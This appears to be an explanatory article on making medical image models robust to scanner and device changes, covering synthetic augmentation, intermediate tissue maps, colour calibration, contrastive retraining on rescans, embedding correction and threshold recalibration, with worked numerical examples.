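People can notice that an image looks odd and respond by reading more slowly, looking again or asking for another picture. Screening programmes, for example, call some women back for a technical repeat. A model that must score every image has none of these options unless its developers add them. Being able to stop and check probably helps people with difficult images, but it can't fully explain their robustness. People were more robust than the networks of 2018 even when they saw each picture for a fifth of a second, which left little time for a second look.

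## Remedies: varied training, corrected inputs, corrected features and new thresholds

Most models can't request a better image, so developers and the people who buy new equipment have to deal with the change. They can vary the training images, correct each new image before it reaches the model, correct the embeddings, or move the decision threshold. Corrections later in this sequence tend to take less work, but they can't recover information lost in an earlier step.

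### Random contrast and resolution

The usual first remedy is augmentation, in which the training software randomly changes the colour, size or contrast of each image but keeps its label the same. This needs no images from the new device, but somebody has to guess which changes will occur. Even a good guess may not be enough, since training on altered screenshots did not help UI-TARS-1.5 with zoomed pages. The changes must also keep the label valid. If the software darkens an X-ray until a faint tumour disappears, the image no longer supports the label "tumour".

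*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2023) took augmentation to an extreme and trained a network on only synthetic images to outline brain regions in scans. At each training step, the software picks a map that labels every point in a brain with its tissue, bends the map a little, gives every tissue a random brightness and adds noise. White matter might have a brightness of 40 and grey matter 210 in one image, then 180 and 90 in the next. Because brightness doesn't reliably identify the tissue, the network has to use the shapes and arrangement of the regions. Although relying on layout is a weakness on web pages, it works well for brains because their regions are in nearly the same places from one person to the next.

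The software also varies resolution. It blurs the image as a thick slice would, keeps one slice every few millimetres, and enlarges the result back to a 1 mm grid. The training target is still the original sharp map, so the network learns to draw 1 mm outlines from coarse images.

Billot and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. Two outlines of 100 points each that share 90 points score 0.90. Conventional networks scored 0.91 on the kind of scan they had trained on, and SynthSeg scored 0.88. On scans of the same general type from other collections, SynthSeg scored 0.025 higher than those networks on average. On 2,393 real scans with 5 mm slices, SynthSeg scored about 0.78, compared with 0.64 for an older program that adapts to contrast but doesn't allow for thick slices.

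When the gap between slices grew from 1 mm to 7 mm, SynthSeg's score fell by only 0.038, and missing detail probably caused most of that drop. Conventional networks retrained for each resolution did better than SynthSeg on scans like those they were trained on, but at 7 mm this advantage almost disappeared.

Making the artificial images more realistic made the results worse. Versions of SynthSeg that imitated the contrast and resolution of each test collection scored 0.026 lower on average than the original. Billot and colleagues suggest that wide variation makes up for errors in the simulation. If the simulated brightness of grey matter is slightly wrong, a wide range will still include the real value, which a narrow range may miss.

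The method needs a label for every tissue that appears in the image, including tissue outside the brain. Random contrast also doesn't prepare a network for unusual anatomy. The remedy for this population shift was more variety in the brains rather than in the scanners. Adding 1,000 automatically produced maps, half of them from a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, to 20 hand-drawn ones raised the score by 0.047 for 30 people with very large ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces.

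A later version, SynthSeg+, performs better than SynthSeg on coarse scans but slightly worse on sharp ones. *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI* reports scores up to 0.016 higher at low resolution and up to 0.014 lower at 1 mm. Researchers have also used artificial images to train models that remove the skull from scans, align scans and sharpen coarse ones, according to *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging*.

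### A tissue map between scan and diagnosis

Another approach is to split the model in two so that only one part depends on the device. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) does this for optical coherence tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the retina from reflected infrared light. One network converts the scan into a map with 15 classes of tissue, disease and image fault. A second network uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a specialist.

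The developers trained the mapping network on 877 scans and the referral network on 14,884. In each of the 877 scans, people had outlined about three of the 128 slices by hand. A map of a swollen retina should be much the same whichever device made the scan, so when a clinic buys a different scanner, the developers have to repeat only the smaller job of training the mapping network.

On the original device, the system gave the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. A single network that went directly from scan to referral had the same error rate, so the map did not improve accuracy there. The map helped on another manufacturer's scanner, where retraining only the mapping network reduced the error rate from 46.6% to 3.4% on scans of 116 patients. The lower figure represents only four patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, which is still far below 46.6%.

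The referral network can't use any sign of disease that the 15 classes leave out. Some regions of a scan are too unclear for anyone to identify the tissue, so the team trained five mapping networks and used all of their maps. Experts still have to outline the tissue in scans from every new type of device.

Later systems reduce that work. *Deep learning based retinal hard exudates quantification of optical coherence tomography* describes a model that outlines fatty deposits in the retina. The model was trained on images from three devices together. The paper calls its performance device-agnostic, but good results on those devices would be weak evidence that it works on a fourth. *MICAFlow*, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis, combines the two ideas covered so far. It uses SynthSeg to turn scans of different contrasts into tissue maps, then uses those maps to align the scans,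 without retraining for each contrast.

### Correcting the image

Inputs can be corrected without changing the model. Flattening photographed pages recovered most of the accuracy that document models had lost. Stain normalisation, a similar remedy in pathology, adjusts the colours of each slide and needs only a reference image or a set of typical colours to match.

However, scanners differ in more than colour. In the earlier example, a row of pixels crosses the edge of a nucleus. One scanner records the row as 200, 200, 167, 133, 100, 100, and another, which sharpens its images, records 200, 211, 167, 133, 89, 100. Both rows average 150, so matching the averages changes nothing. Matching the spread as well turns the sharpened row into about 195, 205, 165, 135, 95, 105, which still has a light rim on one side of the edge and a dark rim on the other.

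*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* notes that stain normalisation doesn't remove the models' dependence on the slide. Normalisation can also remove useful information. If a slide is unusually purple because it is full of tumour nuclei, shifting its colours towards those of a typical slide weakens a sign of cancer.

*Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* examines a method that avoids this mistake. A laboratory scans a calibration slide whose true colours it knows from a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light of each wavelength passes through the slide. Any difference between the scan and the known colours must come from the scanner, so the correction doesn't depend on how much tumour the patients' slides contain. The correction can't undo blur or sharpening.

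### Retraining on matched scans

Several teams have used paired rescans to teach pathology models what ordinary training leaves out, that two different scans can show the same tissue.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its embeddings. Their method, ScanGen, moves embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners closer together and embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner further apart. It simultaneously trains the small network on a medical task, here predicting a mutation in the EGFR gene from slides of lung cancer. The team used 54 specimens for the matching and 224 others for testing, all scanned on the same six scanners.

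For five foundation models, variation between scanners fell by 8% to 69%, and the AUC for the mutation rose slightly in every case. However, the measure of variation divides the standard deviation of a model's raw scores for each specimen by the size of their average, so it can fall even when the scanners agree no better. If two scanners' scores differ by 0.2, the measure is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, for scores of 0.1 and 0.3, but 0.1/2.2, or about 0.05, for scores of 2.1 and 2.3. Some of the improvement could therefore come from scores moving away from zero rather than from closer agreement.

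Training with three types of scanner reduced variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The pair that appeared most often in the least useful combinations came from one manufacturer, Leica, so a laboratory that collects rescans for this purpose should probably choose scanners that differ as much as possible.

ScanGen has to be trained again for each medical task. Filiot and colleagues instead retrained the foundation models, so any later task can use them. Across ten models, the mean PathoROB robustness index, which compares the influence of tissue and hospital on a tile's neighbours, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Every model improved, though Phikon reached only 0.63. In the Camelyon collection, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.019 to 0.702, although none of Camelyon's five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining. When the team grouped the new embeddings without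 using labels, the groups largely matched the diagnosis and no longer matched the hospital.

The average scores show little sign that removing the scanner's traces also removed biological information. On 63 whole-slide tasks, the mean score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. H0-mini did slightly worse on a collection of single-tile tasks, and GenBio-PathFM was very slightly worse at predicting gene activity. Results on individual tasks were more mixed. For example, five models improved at predicting HER2 status and five got worse, so a laboratory would need to check the task it cares about.

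All four researchers work at Waiv, the company that releases two of the retrained models, Phaet and Mascaret. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that their paper also doesn't explain how they did the retraining, and introduces SPECTRA, an alternative with public code.

SPECTRA learns from a public collection with 91 versions of the same set of tissues, one for each combination of 13 staining methods and seven scanners. The model receives a tile from one version and has to find the same location among 900 tiles from another. In ordinary contrastive learning, a model can narrow the choice by recognising the scanner. Here, all 900 tiles share one scanner and one stain, so the model has to use the tissue.

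The training changes fewer than 5% as many numbers as the model contains, and the best results came within 200 steps. Its effect on the robustness index is almost the same as that of Waiv's undisclosed method:

| Model | Original index | After Waiv's retraining | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
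| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's figures are slightly inflated because its developers used this index to decide when to stop training. They also tested whether models could match tiles between two scanners kept out of training. The share of tiles matched correctly from among 256 candidates rose from 75–98% to over 99% for all seven models. However, the tissue locations were the same as in training, so this shows transfer to new scanners but not to new tissue.

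Calibration got worse for four of the seven models, so anyone who switches to a retrained model should set its threshold again. Scores also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on a test built from the TCGA archive, by an average of 5 percentage points in those 20. Each hospital code in that archive belongs to a single type of cancer, so a model can score well by recognising the hospital. The drop could mean that the models had lost this shortcut, which would be good, or that they had lost useful biological information, and the tests don't distinguish between the two.

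### Correcting the embeddings

If retraining is impractical, software can adjust the embeddings after the model produces them. The simplest method is to scan some slides on both devices, calculate the average shift in their embeddings and subtract it. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tried to improve on this with SlideRuler, which estimates a separate correction for every slide.

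To correct one region of a slide, SlideRuler uses nine other regions of the same slide. For each of these, it finds similar tissue in stored images from the original scanner and measures how far the region has moved from its matches. A formula that the developers fitted to paired rescans then converts the typical movement into a correction for the region of interest. The laboratory needs only one scan of the new slide.

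Hou and Huang tested two models on 48 slides, each scanned on five scanners. SlideRuler reduced the average distance between scans of the same region by 16.3% to 38.5%. Here are the reductions for SlideRuler and two simpler methods, for scanners that were in the training pairs and for scanners that weren't:

| Method | Prost40M, known scanner | Prost40M, new scanner | DistillPath, known scanner | DistillPath, new scanner |
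|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average shift | 39.3% | 14.5% | 21.3% | 9.7% |
| General linear formula | 48.3% | 28.7% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
| SlideRuler | 38.5% | 25.6% | 21.1% | 16.3% |

For a known scanner, subtracting the average shift worked as well as SlideRuler. SlideRuler was clearly better only for new scanners, where the simple method had to use the average shift of the other scanners. The general formula did best on Prost40M, but on new scanners it moved 20% of regions noticeably further from their originals, compared with 3% for SlideRuler.

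When Hou and Huang replaced the nine regions with regions from a different slide on the same scanner, most of the benefit remained. Using the original slide accounted for only 6.3% to 8.9% of the total reduction. Most of the correction is evidently common to all slides from a scanner, which fits the roughly constant offset that Filiot and colleagues saw in H-Optimus-0.

With SlideRuler, Prost40M could still match 99.7% of regions on new scanners to their originals, so the distances didn't shrink just because all the embeddings moved closer together. Hou and Huang did not test whether the corrected embeddings improve any diagnosis on real slides.

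### When matching averages goes wrong

Without paired rescans, subtracting the difference between the new scanner's average and the training data's average can give badly wrong results if the two groups of patients differ.

Suppose a model gives normal tissue a score of 0 and tumour a score of 2, and calls anything above 1 a tumour. The training set is 60% tumour, so its average score is 1.2. A clinic where 5% of samples are tumour buys a scanner that adds 3 to every score, so the clinic's average is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5, or 3.1. Matching this to the training average means subtracting 1.9 from every score, when the right correction is to subtract the 3 that the scanner added. Normal tissue would then score 1.1 after matching, and the model would call it a tumour.

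| | Original scanner | New scanner | After matching averages | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Tumour | 2 | 5 | 3.1 | 2 |

After the matching, normal tissue scores 1.1, so the model classifies every healthy sample as a tumour. If the training set had been 5% tumour and the clinic 60%, the same method would have subtracted 4.1 and given tumours a score of 0.9, so the model would have missed them all.

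The same error can occur in each number of an embedding. Paired rescans prevent it because both scanners record the same slides. Every slide's score rises by 3, so the average also rises by 3, whatever the share of tumours.

### New thresholds

A local threshold is the easiest remedy, and separate thresholds for each software version controlled most of Mia's false alarms in Aberdeen. But changing the threshold can't correct scores that are in the wrong order. Suppose a model scores three healthy and three ill people, with a threshold of 0.4. One new machine raises every score by 0.25, and another changes the scores unevenly.

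| Person | Old machine | Uniform shift | Uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Healthy 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Healthy 3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Ill 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Ill 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Ill 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

After the uniform shift, the old threshold flags two healthy people, but a new threshold of 0.65 classifies everyone correctly again. After the uneven change, the scores of healthy and ill people overlap, and no threshold classifies more than four of the six correctly. The AUC is 1 in the first two columns of scores and 0.67 in the last.

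A hospital needs cases with a confirmed diagnosis to set a threshold directly, and these may take years to collect. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only the scores. It replaces each score from the new machine with the score at the same percentile on the old machine. If 90% of scores on the new machine are below 0.8, and 90% on the old machine were below 0.5, then 0.8 becomes 0.5. The AUC stays the same because the order of the cases doesn't change.

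The team tested this on mammograms with a model calibrated for Hologic machines. They scored it by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. On images from IMS Giotto machines, the score rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE images it hardly changed, because sensitivity and specificity had moved in opposite directions. For those images, the method mainly restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. About 250 cases from the new machine were enough for good results, and 500 made them stable.

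The method assumes that disease is equally common in the data from both machines, so it has the same weakness as matching averages. In the tumour example, it would make the model label about 60% of the clinic's samples as tumours when only 5% are. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown.

A larger model can sometimes supply the missing information about how common the disease is. But laboratories may want a small, fast model for routine use. A common way to make one is distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large model's answers. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, found that distillation can lose robustness to changes of scanner. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells on slides from two scanners and tested them on a third.

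| Small network (ResNet-18) on the new scanner | F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained without a large model | 0.711 |
| Distilled from H-Optimus-0 | 0.725 |
| Distilled, with one constant added to all scores | 0.762 |
| Distilled, with internal averages also re-estimated | 0.777 |
| Distilled, then retrained on unlabelled images from the new scanner | 0.788 |
| H-Optimus-0 itself | 0.814 |

Distillation improved the small network's ranking but barely changed its decisions, because the scores had shifted on the new scanner. Gao and colleagues added a constant to every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. They chose the constant that made the small network agree best with the large one on unlabelled cells. This worked as well as choosing a threshold with the correct labels, and five images were nearly enough.

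This correction still worked when the team changed the share of dividing cells to 20% or 60%. Keeping the old share of positive answers gave an F1 score 0.06 to 0.08 lower, because it ignores changes in how common these cells are. However, the correction depends on the large model being right. UNI, one of the four large models in the study, had a badly chosen threshold of its own, and the correction based on it raised F1 by only 0.004. The study covers only one kind of cancer and three scanners.

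### Planning an equipment change

If a pathology laboratory that uses a model to flag tumours plans to replace its scanner, the best time to prepare is while the old one still works, because the laboratory can then scan the same slides on both.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of slides needed. Suppose scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.25, but the change in a slide's score from one scanner to the other has a standard deviation of only 0.05. To estimate the average change with a standard error of 0.01, the laboratory would need 1,250 different patients on each scanner, or 25 slides scanned on both. It should still rescan more than 25, including healthy tissue, several kinds of tumour and many cases near the threshold, because a small set could show the average change but miss a problem with a rare tumour.

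The next step is to compare the two scores for each slide. If nearly all the scores have moved by the same amount, the laboratory can move the threshold by that amount. If the scores of healthy slides have moved more than those of tumour slides, or the ranking of the slides has changed a lot, a new threshold won't be enough and the developer will have to correct the embeddings or retrain the model. Counting the slides that change from positive to negative or back is also worthwhile, because Thiringer and colleagues found that this can happen often even when the AUC is stable.

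A breast-screening service can't X-ray women twice just to compare machines. It could run the old and new machines side by side for a few weeks and compare the scores, after checking that the women on each are similar in age and risk. For a software upgrade, the manufacturer might be able to process the same stored detector data with both versions, which would give true pairs of images without extra radiation.

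The laboratory should test the new threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it, preferably ones with confirmed diagnoses. It may also need permission to change the threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that regulators control changes to approved medical software, and that a developer has to agree in advance on any procedure for automatic adjustment.

After the switch, the laboratory should track the share of positive results separately for each scanner, since an overall figure can hide a problem with one of them. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, to check whether the patients have changed rather than the scanner. The rescanned slides are worth keeping because, as long as their stain hasn't faded, the laboratory can scan them again after every software update and see within a day whether the scores have changed.
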